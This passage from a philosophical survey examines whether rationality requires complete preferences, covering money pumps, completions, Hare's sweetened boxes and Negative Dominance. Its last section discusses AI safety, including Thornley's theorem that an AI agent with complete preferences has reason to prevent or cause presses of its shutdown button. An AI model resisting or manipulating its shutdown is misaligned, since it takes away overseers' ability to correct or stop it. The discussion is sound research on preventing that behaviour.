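Taking both bets guarantees a profit of $5. An agent with a single probability will always want at least one, because the first is favourable at any probability below 0.6 and the second at any probability above 0.4. But an agent whose probabilities run from 0.3 to 0.7 has no settled view of either bet and might refuse both. Elga thinks that refusing both would be irrational, and that no good rule for acting on unsharp beliefs forbids it.

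One reply is that an agent that has refused the first bet should take the second. Elga objects that this agent has the same prospects from the second bet as someone who was never offered the first, so both should treat it the same way. This objection relies on decision-tree separability, so anyone who rejects that principle in the case of money pumps can reject it here too. Others reply that the agent's way of choosing is at fault rather than its beliefs, or that refusing both bets is unlucky but not irrational. Defenders of completeness can therefore cite Elga's argument as a parallel case, but not as independent support.

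Thin evidence also seems to justify some imprecise beliefs, such as the range of probabilities for the new orchestra's survival. The parallel with preferences is strongest when an agent is trying to judge which option is better, and weaker when the choice is a matter of taste.

### What an undecided agent might be failing to do

Defenders of completeness can answer that beliefs and preferences have different roles. A person can put off forming a belief indefinitely but can't put off acting, and a rational agent should be ready to decide. This is a good reason to value decisiveness, but decisiveness doesn't require complete preferences. The agent can choose the clarinet job by forming an intention to take it, and an intention is not a preference. An agent that can form and keep an intention to take any of its maximal options is ready to decide even if its preferences are incomplete.

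Broome's principle of enkrasia makes the demand for decisiveness more precise. It requires people to intend to do what they believe they ought to do, when doing it depends on their intending to. An agent is therefore incoherent if it believes that it ought to rank law and music by Friday, and that it will do so only if it intends to, but does not intend to. The principle does not prohibit the gap in the agent's preferences itself, and the agent can also comply by giving up the belief that it ought to rank the jobs.

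One could also reply that Jane may leave careers unranked while she has never compared them, but that someone who compares two options and still has no ranking has failed at something. Comparing seems to aim at a ranking, as inquiry aims at an answer. But a detective can study the evidence, reason well, and still fail to name the murderer. And the person comparing careers may not have failed at all. If the two careers are on a par, as Chang thinks, someone who concludes that neither is better and that they aren't equal has found the right answer.

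The most promising reply is that a gap can be incoherent in combination with other attitudes, even if it is harmless alone. In *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability* (2023), Fullhart and Martinez count a set of attitudes as coherent if there is a possible world where the person has exactly those attitudes and all of them are satisfied. A belief is satisfied when it is true, and a desire when the person gets what they want. On this test, someone who believes that *p*, and that if *p* then *q*, may coherently fail to believe *q*. But if they also want to believe *q* exactly when it is true, they are incoherent, because their beliefs and this desire can all be satisfied only if they believe *q*.

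A similar argument could be made about the jobs, but it would also imply that curiosity is irrational, which it is not. Suppose an agent believes that either one job is better or they are equally good, and wants its preferences to match. If the belief is true and the agent gets what it wants, it has no gap, so an agent with the belief, the desire and the gap fails the test. But anyone who wants to know the answer to a question and doesn't know it yet would fail for the same reason. Even if the argument were right about the jobs, it would apply only to agents that think their options are comparable, so Raz's followers would have nothing to correct.

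### Preferences that could be completed

Some philosophers, including Richard Jeffrey, Mark Kaplan and James Joyce, take a middle position. They allow gaps as long as the agent's preferences have a coherent completion, which is a way of filling the gaps that satisfies all the axioms of expected utility theory. On this view, an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A is irrational because adding preferences cannot remove the cycle. The agent in the jobs example is not irrational, because each weight it accepts gives a coherent completion.

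Part of this condition is easy to meet. Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that every partial order (a transitive ranking that may leave pairs unranked but has no ties between different options) can be extended to a complete order. Bengt Hansson later proved a version that allows ties. The proof puts one option of an unranked pair above the other and adds whatever follows by transitivity. In the jobs example, putting L above C also puts L+ above C, because L+ is already above L. This can't create a cycle, since that would require C to have been at least as high as L already. For a finite set of options, one can repeat the step until no gaps are left. For infinite sets, the general proof relies on the axiom of choice, so it shows that a completion exists without showing how to construct one.

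There are usually many completions. Even the three jobs have five, because C could go above L+, level with it, between L+ and L, level with L, or below L. Ten options with a gap between every pair have 3,628,800 completions without ties, and more if ties are allowed. The theorem shows that an agent could fill its gaps without contradicting itself, but it doesn't show that the agent should fill them, or which completion it should choose.

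Szpilrajn's theorem also doesn't guarantee that a completion will satisfy the axioms that govern risk. Our agent is indifferent between a coin toss that yields L or C and a middling job that scores 6 for both pay and meaning, though it can't rank the middling job against either L or C. If it filled those gaps by ranking L and C above the middling job, the result could be complete and transitive, but it would violate independence, because a toss between two jobs that are better than the middling one should also be better than it. Aumann's one-way utility function, when it exists, provides a coherent completion that avoids such combinations.

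If rationality doesn't require complete preferences, it isn't obvious why it should require preferences to be compatible with a complete ranking, as the middle position holds. The best answer is that if an agent's preferences can't be completed, that is a sign that they already conflict with one another. An agent can then accept the condition without treating complete preferences as an ideal. Someone who has concluded that neither job is at least as good as the other can accept that their preferences *could* be completed, while thinking that every completion would misrepresent the jobs by ranking one at least as high as the other.

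### Bradley's weaker condition

If completeness is optional, transitivity may be too strong as well. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that transitivity forces agents to compare options that they may reasonably leave unranked. Bradley instead favours a condition named after the economist Kotaro Suzumura:

If X₁ ≿ X₂, X₂ ≿ X₃, and so on up to Xₙ, then the agent does not strictly prefer Xₙ to X₁.

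This condition rules out any cycle of weak preferences that contains a strict one, but it doesn't require the agent to rank X₁ against Xₙ. Suzumura proved that preferences have a complete and transitive extension exactly when they satisfy it. For complete preferences, the condition is equivalent to transitivity.

Bradley's example is a teacher who knows only roughly how well three pupils are doing:

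| Pupil | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher ignores differences between overlapping scores. She ranks Ann above Bob, because Ann is clearly better at maths and their English scores overlap. She ranks Bob and Carol equally, because each is clearly better at one subject. She leaves Ann and Carol unranked, because their scores overlap in both subjects. Transitivity would require her to rank Ann above Carol. Suzumura's condition requires only that she not rank Carol above Ann, and Bradley thinks rationality requires nothing more.

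The example is open to question. If Bob's English scores rose by a point, he and Carol would each still be better at one subject, and the teacher would still rank them equally. By the sweetening test, the teacher has a preferential gap between Bob and Carol rather than indifference, so transitivity doesn't require any ranking of Ann and Carol.

A clearer case adds a third lawyer's job, M, which has the same pay and duties as L but is across the street. The agent prefers L+ to L and is indifferent between L and M, but has never compared L+ with M. Its preferences violate transitivity but satisfy Suzumura's condition. It can complete them consistently only by preferring L+ to M. Its failure to have this preference resembles a failure to believe something that follows from one's other beliefs. This is excusable while the agent hasn't thought about it, but much harder to justify once it considers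 all three jobs together. Bradley's condition is therefore most convincing for preferences that the agent hasn't yet worked through.

Bradley also changes the rule for choosing. Under Sen's rule, the agent may take L+ or M from the three jobs, because it prefers neither L nor L+ to M. Bradley's rule, Strong Maximality, also eliminates any option that the agent regards as equal to one already eliminated. It eliminates L because L+ is better, and then M because the agent regards M as equal to L. Bradley proves that, for finite sets of options, this rule always leaves at least one option exactly when preferences satisfy Suzumura's condition. But if L is unavailable, the agent may choose M over L+, although it has learned nothing new about either job.

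Suzumura had a different reason for weakening transitivity. In a Japanese survey of work on his condition, Suzumura (2005) objects that transitive indifference would require people to detect infinitely small differences. Yet the usual example of this problem, someone who is indifferent between each cup of coffee and the next, slightly sweeter one but prefers the first cup to the last, still violates his condition. To satisfy it and keep that preference, the person would have to stop being indifferent between some neighbouring cups, and could have gaps there instead.

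### When reasons require a ranking

An agent's preferences can be coherent but unreasonably incomplete. An agent that wants more money and knows that L and L+ are otherwise identical has a clear reason to prefer L+, and it fails to respond to that reason if it has no preference between them. A person who can't rank losing a fingernail against losing a hand fails in the same way. Such cases support a requirement to have particular preferences, but they don't support completeness, because in other cases the reasons may not favour either option.

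Making up one's mind may have benefits even when the options don't settle the matter. Someone who keeps switching between law school and a conservatory could pay fees at both without graduating from either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar argument by Benjamin Kiesewetter, who thinks that people have reason not to maintain intentions they won't carry out, because doing so tends to waste resources. But the student could avoid the waste by sticking to one course without preferring it. A ranking is more useful to someone who has to tell an adviser in advance how to handle many offers, since the adviser can't ask about each one.

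Reasons of this kind concern the benefits of having a preference, not the merits of the options. Similarly, if a tyrant fined people for believing that the Earth is round, the fine would be no reason to doubt that it is. Such reasons also don't settle what is rational. Broome points out that if an evil demon were going to destroy the world unless you had contradictory beliefs, you might have overwhelming reason to have them, but you still wouldn't be fully rational if you did. In the same way, a student might have an excellent reason to find a way to rank law and music, although their earlier lack of a preference was not a mistake about either career.

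## What gaps cost in choice under uncertainty

When an agent with gaps in its preferences knows the outcome of each option, it can choose sensibly by avoiding any option that is worse than another. To choose between gambles, it also needs principles that connect its preferences over outcomes to its preferences over gambles. Several plausible principles of this kind agree when preferences are complete but conflict when there are gaps. Some philosophers take these conflicts as indirect evidence that gaps are irrational.

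### Hare's two boxes

Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, considers a person who has no preference between two items, A and B, even after a slight improvement to one of them. A fair coin determines which of two closed boxes contains A and which contains B. Someone then adds a dollar to one of the boxes. Hare asks whether rationality requires the person to take the box with the dollar.

The same question arises with jobs. Suppose a recruiter tosses a coin to decide which of two envelopes contains the clarinettist's job, C, and which contains the lawyer's job, L. The recruiter then adds one point to the pay of whichever job is in the right-hand envelope. With the raise, the clarinettist's job (C+) scores 5 for pay and 8 for meaning, and the lawyer's job (L+) scores 9 for pay and 4 for meaning.

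| Envelope | Heads | Tails | Expected value if the weight on pay is 0.3 | Expected value if it is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | C | L | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Right | L+ | C+ | 6.3 | 6.7 |

An agent with a multi-utility representation prefers the right envelope, because it has the higher expected value at every weight the agent accepts. But if the coin landed heads, the choice is between C and L+, and if it landed tails, the choice is between L and C+. The agent has a gap between the options in both cases, so it knows in advance that it would not prefer the right envelope if it could see inside both.

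Hare's main argument for taking the sweetened right envelope uses a third envelope, which contains C+ on heads and L+ on tails. This envelope is better than the left one however the coin lands. It offers the same jobs as the right envelope with the same chances, so the agent should be indifferent between them. By transitivity, the agent should prefer the right envelope to the left.

The philosopher Ralf Bader pointed out that this verdict follows from a principle called Stochastic Dominance. Suppose we can pair equally likely outcomes of two gambles so that the agent prefers each outcome of the first gamble to its partner in the second. The agent must then prefer the first gamble, even if one outcome in a pair occurs on heads and the other on tails. This principle is much weaker than expected utility theory. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) uses Hare's case to illustrate how the principle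 can guide choices where incomparability leaves expected value undefined.

### Prospectism and the weak money pump

Hare leans towards a rule he calls prospectism, which permits an agent to choose an option if it has the highest expected utility on at least one coherent completion of the agent's preferences. Every completion ranks L+ above L and C+ above C, and so ranks the right envelope above the left. Prospectism therefore requires the agent to take the right envelope. Paul Weirich and I. J. Good had proposed similar rules earlier.

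Peterson (2015), in *Prospectism and the weak money pump argument*, objects that prospectism leaves an agent open to exploitation by a money pump. Some completions of the agent's preferences rank C above L, so the agent may give up L for C. Others rank L−, the lawyer's job with a dollar less pay, above C, so the agent may then give up C for L−. The pump is weak because prospectism permits both swaps without requiring either.

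Kaivanto's repair, in *Ensemble prospectism* (2017), is to consider all the coherent completions together instead of one at a time. A simple count shows how this could help. There are three ways to rank C, L and L− without ties while keeping L above L−. L is above C in two of them, and C is above L− in two, so an agent that followed the majority would make neither swap. But under such a count, a dollar could settle the choice between law and music, which the agent's gap was meant to exclude.

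Kaivanto's own rule is immune to Peterson's pump. It also gives the agent a better than even chance of picking whichever option turns out to have the higher utility. This advantage exists only if one option does have the higher utility, which someone who thinks law and music are incomparable would deny.

### The case for taking either box

Bales, Cohen and Handfield argue in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* that an agent may take either box. They defend a principle called Competitiveness. Under this principle, if the agent's choice has no effect on how the coin lands, the agent may choose any option whose result is no worse than any alternative's, whichever way the coin lands. The left box passes this test, so prospectism must be wrong to forbid it.

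Miriam Schoenfield defended a similar principle in 2014. She objected that her opponents require people to make choices even when those people are certain that the choices will bring no improvement in value, and accused her opponents of an "expected-value fetish". Bader answered that Stochastic Dominance is enough to require the agent to take the sweetened box. Someone can accept that principle without caring about expected value.

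*Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson 2025) shows that an agent can't always defer to the preferences it would have if it knew how the coin had landed. Suppose one gamble gives you L+ on heads and L on tails, and another gives you the reverse. You know you won't be indifferent between them once you see the coin, but you should be indifferent now. A defender of Competitiveness has to explain why we may defer to a future lack of preference but not to a future lack of indifference.

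Francis and Gustafsson also consider the idea that a gamble matters only because it might bring an outcome the agent prefers. If so, a state of the world in which the agent prefers neither outcome should count for nothing, and the remaining states should settle the matter. This leads to a cycle when there are three equally likely states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | L+ | C | L |
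| Gamble 2 | L | L+ | C |
| Gamble 3 | C | L | L+ |

The agent prefers gamble 1's outcome to gamble 2's in state 1 and has a gap in the other two states, so it should prefer gamble 1. By the same reasoning, it should prefer gamble 2 to gamble 3 and gamble 3 to gamble 1. Yet all three gambles offer the same jobs with the same chances. Bales and colleagues are attracted to a stronger version of Competitiveness, which requires agents to choose a competitive option when only some options are competitive. In pairwise choices, that version would require the same cycle, but the weaker version, which is all they set out to defend, would not.

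Competitiveness also has odd consequences for agents that handle simple risks in the ordinary way. *Of marbles and matchsticks* (Lederman 2023) gives an example, adapted here to jobs. One contract always scores 6 for meaning, but its pay scores 2 on heads and 10 on tails. Another always scores 6 for pay, but its meaning scores 4 on heads and 10 on tails. To a risk-neutral agent, the first contract is worth the same as a sure job scoring 6 on both counts. The second is worth the same as a sure job scoring 6 for pay and 7 for meaning, which is better. But whichever way the coin lands, the agent has a gap between the two contracts' results, so Competitiveness lets it take the first.

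Finally, Francis and Gustafsson argue for the step in Hare's argument that opponents are most likely to question, which is that it doesn't matter which side of the coin brings which job. They add a job, D, that is worse than both C and L in every respect. Since the agent can easily compare C with D, it shouldn't care which of two equally likely states brings C and which brings D. The same goes for L and D. Now take three equally likely states:

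| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | C | L | D |
| Swap C and D | D | L | C |
| Swap D and L | L | D | C |
| Swap D and C | L | C | D |

The agent is indifferent to each swap, so by transitivity it is indifferent between the first row and the last. Those rows have the same outcome in state 3, so the agent can ignore that state. In the other two states, the rows differ only in which state yields C and which yields L. The agent therefore shouldn't care which state yields which, and should take the sweetened envelope.

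This argument relies on the Sure-Thing Principle, which lets an agent ignore states where two gambles have the same outcome. Some philosophers reject the principle for other reasons. Even so, the case for taking the sweetened box is much stronger than the case against. Defenders of gaps have to give up state-by-state reasoning in cases like Hare's, but they have good reasons to do so that don't depend on completeness.

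### Lederman's conflict

Lederman found a conflict that remains even for someone who takes the sweetened box. It concerns a principle called Negative Dominance:

If an agent prefers one gamble to another, then it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second.

Hare's case doesn't conflict with Negative Dominance. The right envelope might contain L+, the left might contain L, and the agent prefers L+ to L. These outcomes occur on different sides of the coin, but that doesn't affect whether the principle is satisfied.

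In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, Lederman describes a consumer who likes apples and oranges but has no settled rate of exchange between them. Here (4, −2) means gaining four apples and losing two oranges, and (0, 0) means keeping what the consumer already has. The consumer has a gap between (4, −2) and (0, 0), and another between (−2, 4) and (0, 0). Our agent would have the same gaps if the numbers stood for changes in pay and meaning, because each trade is worth 2.2 points at one extreme weight and −0.2 at the other.

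Now suppose the consumer can take a gamble with an even chance of (4, −2) or (−2, 4). On average, it adds one apple and one orange, which the consumer would accept as a sure thing. But the consumer prefers neither possible result to (0, 0), so Negative Dominance forbids preferring the gamble.

One could reply that the consumer has no reason to go by the average. An even chance of gaining four of each fruit or losing two of each has the same average, but it is a very different gamble, because the consumer can easily rank its prizes. Lederman therefore uses averages only for gambles in which a single kind of fruit is at stake. The conflict returns once we add independence, the axiom under which mixing two gambles with the same third gamble doesn't change how they compare:

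1. An even chance of gaining or losing four apples is worth the same to the consumer as (0, 0). So is an even chance of gaining or losing four oranges.
2. By independence, a four-sided die with the prizes (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4) is also worth the same as (0, 0).
3. Improve two of the prizes by adding four oranges to (−4, 0) and four apples to (0, −4). The prizes are now (4, 0), (−4, 4), (0, 4) and (4, −4), and the consumer prefers the improved die to (0, 0).
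4. Two of these prizes, (−4, 4) and (0, 4), differ only in apples, so an even chance of them is worth the same as (−2, 4). The other two, (4, 0) and (4, −4), differ only in oranges, so an even chance of them is worth the same as (4, −2).
5. By independence again, the improved die is worth the same as an even chance of (−2, 4) or (4, −2). The consumer therefore prefers that gamble to (0, 0), contrary to Negative Dominance.

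The proof assumes that the consumer is neutral about risk and values each extra apple or orange as much as the last, but Lederman shows that much weaker assumptions are enough. One version of the result holds for consumers who dislike risk or gradually tire of apples, as long as each gamble on one kind of fruit is worth the same as some sure amount of it, and suitable gambles exist to match sure amounts. Another version doesn't even require these gambles to have an exact sure equivalent. So we can't avoid the result just by denying that a rational agent may be neutral about risk.

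### The conflict in the jobs example

The agent prefers a coin toss between C and L, which is worth 6 at every weight, to the teaching job, which scores 5.9 for both pay and meaning. But it has a gap between teaching and each job the toss could bring, so its preference for the toss violates Negative Dominance. If the recruiter offers C, L and teaching, the agent may take teaching under Sen's rule. If the recruiter offers only teaching and the toss, the agent must take the toss, even though it could turn down both C and L for teaching when all three jobs were on offer.

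Levi's stricter rule and prospectism both remove this oddity, because they exclude teaching when all three jobs are on offer. But both rules let the agent choose teaching when the only alternative is C, or when the only alternative is L. Lederman finds it implausible that teaching should become impermissible when all three are available.

A related conflict arises for choices that affect several people. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, compare the lives of an artist and a banker, and we can again substitute the two careers. A coin decides the jobs of two graduates, Ann and Bob:

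| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | Ann gets L, Bob gets C | Ann gets C, Bob gets L |
| Plan 2 | both get L+ | both get C |

Under plan 1, each graduate has an even chance of L or C. Under plan 2, each has an even chance of L+ or C, which is better for both. Plan 2 therefore seems better overall. But if the two careers are incomparable, each possible result of plan 2 seems incomparable with each possible result of plan 1, so the corresponding version of Negative Dominance implies that plan 2 is not better. Tarsney and colleagues use this to argue against incomparability. Their argument adds to Lederman's puzzle because the claim that a plan is better if it gives everyone better prospects is more compelling than a similar claim about abstract dimensions such as pay and meaning. Some egalitarians, however, reject the claim about prospects.

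### Giving up independence

A defender of gaps can keep Negative Dominance and weaken independence. Lederman proves that one theory of this kind is consistent. On this theory, the agent averages the values of a gamble's prizes whenever she can rank them all against each other, and she follows Stochastic Dominance. She would therefore take the sweetened envelope, but could stay undecided between teaching and the toss.

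The theory gives up the multi-utility representation, which requires independence, and Lederman has not found a comparably simple formula to replace it. It also needs a new explanation of why independence fails. Most critics of the axiom have in mind people who care about security and so dislike adding risk to a sure thing, but Lederman's consumer is neutral about risk. In the theory, the consumer is nevertheless indifferent between (0, 0) and each of the two single-fruit gambles, but not between (0, 0) and an even chance of playing one or the other. Gustafsson's money pump for independence assumes completeness, so it doesn't settle whether these preferences are irrational.

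### Giving up Negative Dominance

Francis and Gustafsson would give up Negative Dominance, the rule that you may prefer one option to another only if you prefer some outcome of the first, taken as a whole, to some outcome of the second. In their example, a job pays $160,000 a year with 35 days' holiday. The alternative is an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values pay and holiday linearly would presumably prefer the first job, even if they couldn't rank it against either of the other packages. This preference violates Negative Dominance. Francis and Gustafsson think the rule gives overall rankings too much importance and leaves out the pay and holiday that the agent cares about.

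Lederman has the opposite worry, that an agent who prefers the toss to teaching but prefers neither job to teaching seems to value a feature of the gamble as a whole rather than anything it might receive. Lederman calls this a fetish too, and wants an explanation of why rationality should require it.

Francis and Gustafsson's account offers one. Compared with teaching, C offers 1.9 fewer points of pay and 2.1 more of meaning, while L offers 2.1 more points of pay and 1.9 fewer of meaning. The chance of more pay therefore outweighs the chance of less, and likewise for meaning. A critic could reply that the agent will never receive both gains, so the extra pay on tails can't make up for the lower pay on heads. But every gamble yields only one of its results, and someone who accepts an even chance of winning $210 or losing $190 won't receive both either. A defender of Negative Dominance has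 to explain why an agent may balance gains against losses across the two sides of a coin when only money is at stake, but not when meaning is also at stake.

Tarsney and colleagues also think that rejecting Negative Dominance is the most natural response for people who believe in incomparability. Believers in incomparability would then also have to reject state-by-state principles like Competitiveness, which imply Negative Dominance.

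### Restricting gaps or filling them

Another response allows gaps but limits where they can occur. The conflict arises only when an agent can't rank either of two options against a third but can rank a mixture of the two against it. Here the two options are C and L, and the third is teaching. An agent that ranked either C or L against teaching would avoid this instance of the conflict, and Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti have developed a theory in which gaps never follow this pattern. Lederman objects that the restriction is arbitrary, because an agent that may be undecided about giving up pay for meaning should also be allowed to be undecided about giving up meaning for pay.

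An agent with complete preferences faces none of these conflicts. If it gave pay a weight of 0.4, it would prefer both C and the toss to teaching. But it has to settle on one weight, even if nothing it cares about favours that weight over another.

Someone who thinks that apparent gaps are vagueness can avoid this problem. On that view, it is determinate that the agent prefers one of the toss's possible results to teaching, even if it is indeterminate which, so its preference for the toss is consistent with Negative Dominance. This is an advantage of the vagueness view, but it doesn't help someone who has other reasons to think the values themselves are incomparable.

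### Evidence or inconvenience

Some of these problems affect only theorists. Expected utility theory with a single utility function is easier to use than any of its rivals, but that is no reason to think rational people have preferences it can describe. The conflict between Negative Dominance and independence is more serious. If rationality required both principles and allowed agents to treat risks to a single good in the usual way, then gaps like the agent's would be irrational.

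Lederman thinks the puzzle should make us somewhat more confident in completeness but isn't strong evidence for it. If a person knows that neither of two outcomes is better and that they aren't equally good, and nothing else is at stake, it is hard to see what reason anyone could give that person to form a preference. So the puzzle strongly supports complete preferences only if it strongly supports the claim that, of any two outcomes, either one is better or they are equally good. Lederman doubts that it does, because the value of outcomes may be more basic than the value of gambles. We can easily tell which of two bundles of dollar bills is worth more, and the difficulty of comparing two casino bets gives us no reason to doubt that ranking.

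For an agent with complete preferences, Negative Dominance is equivalent to the undisputed principle that if every outcome of one gamble is at least as preferred as every outcome of another, the first gamble is at least as preferred as the second. With gaps the two are no longer equivalent, because an agent can fail to prefer any outcome of the toss to teaching without finding teaching at least as good as each of them. The undisputed principle then doesn't apply to the toss. Lederman thinks that Negative Dominance is just as plausible in these cases, but ordinary dominance reasoning no longer supports it, and Francis and Gustafsson's job-offer example is direct evidence against it. No such counterexample to Independence is available here without assuming Negative Dominance. A defender of gaps can therefore reasonably reject Negative Dominance and keep Independence, but must accept that an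 agent sometimes has to prefer a gamble to an option that the agent might still have chosen over each of the gamble's prizes.

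## Whether capable AI systems must have complete preferences

Even if rationality permits gaps in preferences, capable AI systems might not have them. Training could remove the gaps, or a system might fill them itself to do better. AI safety researchers care about this because many expect a system with complete preferences to resist shutdown, and one proposal for preventing this relies on gaps.

### Complete preferences and the off switch

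Suppose an AI agent can either leave its shutdown button alone or make people more or less likely to press it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) sets out a theorem of Thornley's on which the agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will try to cause one if it prefers what it expects after a press. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent looks ahead and has no objection to interfering with the button in itself.

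Under these assumptions, an agent with complete preferences has a reason to interfere with the button unless it is exactly indifferent between stopping and carrying on. An agent with a gap between the two might leave the button alone in many more situations, because a gap can remain after an improvement to one option that would end indifference.

An agent with complete preferences might still accept shutdown if it cared enough about instructions. Thorstad compares such an agent to a dog that wants to eat something unpleasant but drops it when told to. An AI agent that cared what people wanted could also treat a request to shut down as evidence that carrying on would do harm. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) suggests giving the shutdown instruction absolute priority over other tasks. Such an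 agent could rank every pair of options, but it would violate continuity, because no success at its tasks could make up for even a tiny chance of evading shutdown.

These solutions work only if designers give the agent the right attitude to instructions. Thornley intends gaps in the agent's preferences as a failsafe in case the designers fail. An agent with bad goals might still let people shut it down if it had no preference about when that happened.

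### The coherence argument

The best-known reason to expect capable agents to have complete preferences is the coherence argument. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave an early version in 2007, and Arbital's defence of coherent preferences belongs to the same tradition. The argument runs:

1. Certain theorems show that an agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to choose a strategy that is worse, by its own lights, than another available one.
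2. Sufficiently capable agents will not choose such strategies.
3. So sufficiently capable agents will be representable as maximising expected utility.

Thornley objected in 2023 that none of the theorems usually cited establishes the first step. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's theorem both assume completeness, and neither concerns avoidable losses. Dutch book theorems do concern losses, but they constrain beliefs rather than preferences. Thornley thinks Omohundro overlooked completeness by assuming that a transitive ranking must rank every pair of options.

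The complete class theorem comes closest to what the argument needs. Roughly, it establishes that a policy avoids being worse than another in some circumstances and better in none exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the circumstances. Consider three job offers whose value may depend on whether a new orchestra survives:

| Offer | Orchestra survives | Orchestra folds |
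|---|---|---|
| Orchestra post | 9 | 1 |
| Lawyer's job | 6 | 6 |
| Clerical job | 5 | 5 |

The clerical job is worse than the lawyer's job whether or not the orchestra survives, so it is never the best choice, whatever the probability of survival. The lawyer's job is best when that probability is below 0.625, and the orchestra post is best when it is above. An agent that avoids the clerical job therefore acts as if it had assigned a probability to the orchestra's survival.

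But the theorem applies only once the agent has assigned a number to every cell. Suppose one offer brings the clarinettist's job, C, if the orchestra survives and the lawyer's job, L, if it folds, while another brings L either way. An agent with a gap between C and L can't fill in the column for the orchestra surviving with single numbers that reflect its preferences. The theorem concerns how an agent trades off one circumstance against another, and it assumes that the agent can rank the outcomes within each circumstance.

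The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that Thornley was reading the claim too literally, since every theorem has assumptions and nobody can list them all in an informal summary. Shah also offered a simple theorem about an agent that names the amount it would pay to move from any possible world to any other. If the agent can't lose money through a series of swaps that returns it to where it started, its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepted this but pointed out that having no cycles is a weaker condition than transitivity. Shah himself had noted that an agent that names a price for every swap already has complete preferences.

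Both accept that completeness is one of the argument's assumptions. They still disagree, mostly about how people had presented the argument. Shah had earlier argued that coherence alone doesn't show that an AI system will have goals at all, so anyone who expects dangerous goals needs a separate argument for them.

### Requirements and predictions

Gustafsson uses money pumps to argue that rationality requires complete preferences. But the coherence argument depends on the prediction that advanced systems will have complete preferences, which Thornley stresses is a different claim.

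A system could violate a requirement of rationality and still be very capable. Even if Gustafsson is right that lost options shouldn't matter, a system that followed Thornley's policy of refusing options worse than those it had turned down would keep its incomplete preferences without losing money in these money pumps. Training would then have no loss to correct.

AI systems might end up with complete preferences even if incomplete preferences are rational. Companies reward systems for performing well, so training may fill gaps in their preferences if doing so improves performance. Whether capable systems will have complete preferences therefore depends on what training and self-modification tend to produce.

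### Contracts that fill gaps

*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) gives an argument of this kind. It treats an agent with gaps in its preferences as a committee whose members each have complete preferences. The committee accepts a swap only if every member prefers it. Wentworth had once argued that such a committee could keep its gaps without losing anything, but he changed his mind when a colleague pointed out that the members could make contracts with one another.

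In their example, John and David are choosing a pizza to share. Three of the possible toppings matter for the argument, and this is how much each is worth to them:

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| David | 1 | 3 | 2 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom but disagree about how anchovy compares with each. As a pair, they have the same pattern of preferences as the agent that prefers the better-paid lawyer's job, L+, to L but can't rank either against C. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. These vetoes can leave them with mushroom even though both prefer pepperoni.

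Suppose that on a quarter of evenings they have a mushroom pizza and someone offers them anchovy instead. On the other evenings they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni. Before they know which kind of evening it will be, they can agree to give up some of their vetoes:

| Agreement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's average | John's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 25% | 75% | 0% | 2.5 | 1.25 |
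| Both give up their vetoes | 0% | 25% | 75% | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| John gives up his veto, and David has a one-in-three chance of giving up his | 0% | 75% | 25% | 2.75 | 1.5 |

David would refuse the second agreement because he would lose too much anchovy. The third keeps the amount of anchovy the same and replaces all the mushroom with pepperoni, so each of them gains a quarter of a point. Wentworth and Lorell argue that some random agreement of this kind is available whenever a gap remains after one option is slightly improved. They conclude that agents with such gaps have an incentive to remove them, and that this process stops only when a utility function can describe their preferences.

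One reader objected that a contract like the third doesn't secure every available gain. If someone offered anchovy for the mushroom pizza and then pepperoni for the anchovy, John and David would end up with pepperoni only a third of the time. Wentworth answered that the contract doesn't have to be the best one, because keeping the gaps is a mistake as long as some contract improves on them.

The argument has other limits, several of which Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge. If John and David disagree about which offers are likely, no contract may appeal to both. Contracts can also be expensive to make. Some swaps can't be reversed, so there may be no later trade to compensate the loser. For instance, if a rescue boat had room for only one of them, neither would give up the place in return for a future favour. And a utility function over pizzas doesn't guarantee that the pair will maximise *expected*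 utility when they face risks, because maximising expected utility also requires their preferences to satisfy independence.

### Planning instead of contracts

Thornley's main reply is that John and David lose out because they judge each swap on its own. An agent that knew both swaps were coming could rule out ending up with mushroom, since it could have pepperoni instead. It wouldn't need a contract to do this. If it didn't know about the second swap, it might miss the pepperoni, but it wouldn't notice the loss, so it would have no reason to change its preferences.

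Wentworth objected that real agents often expect further offers without knowing which ones will come. Thornley answered that such agents can treat this uncertainty as a gamble. Suppose John and David have mushroom, and swapping it for anchovy would give them a 60% chance of a later offer of pepperoni, which they would accept. The swap to anchovy is then worth 2.4 to David and 2.2 to John. Each values mushroom less than that, so the pair should swap. If the chance of the later offer is only 30%, the swap is worth 2.7 to David but 1.6 to John, which is less than mushroom is worth to him. The pair then has a gap between swapping and keeping the mushroom, and neither choice is a mistake.

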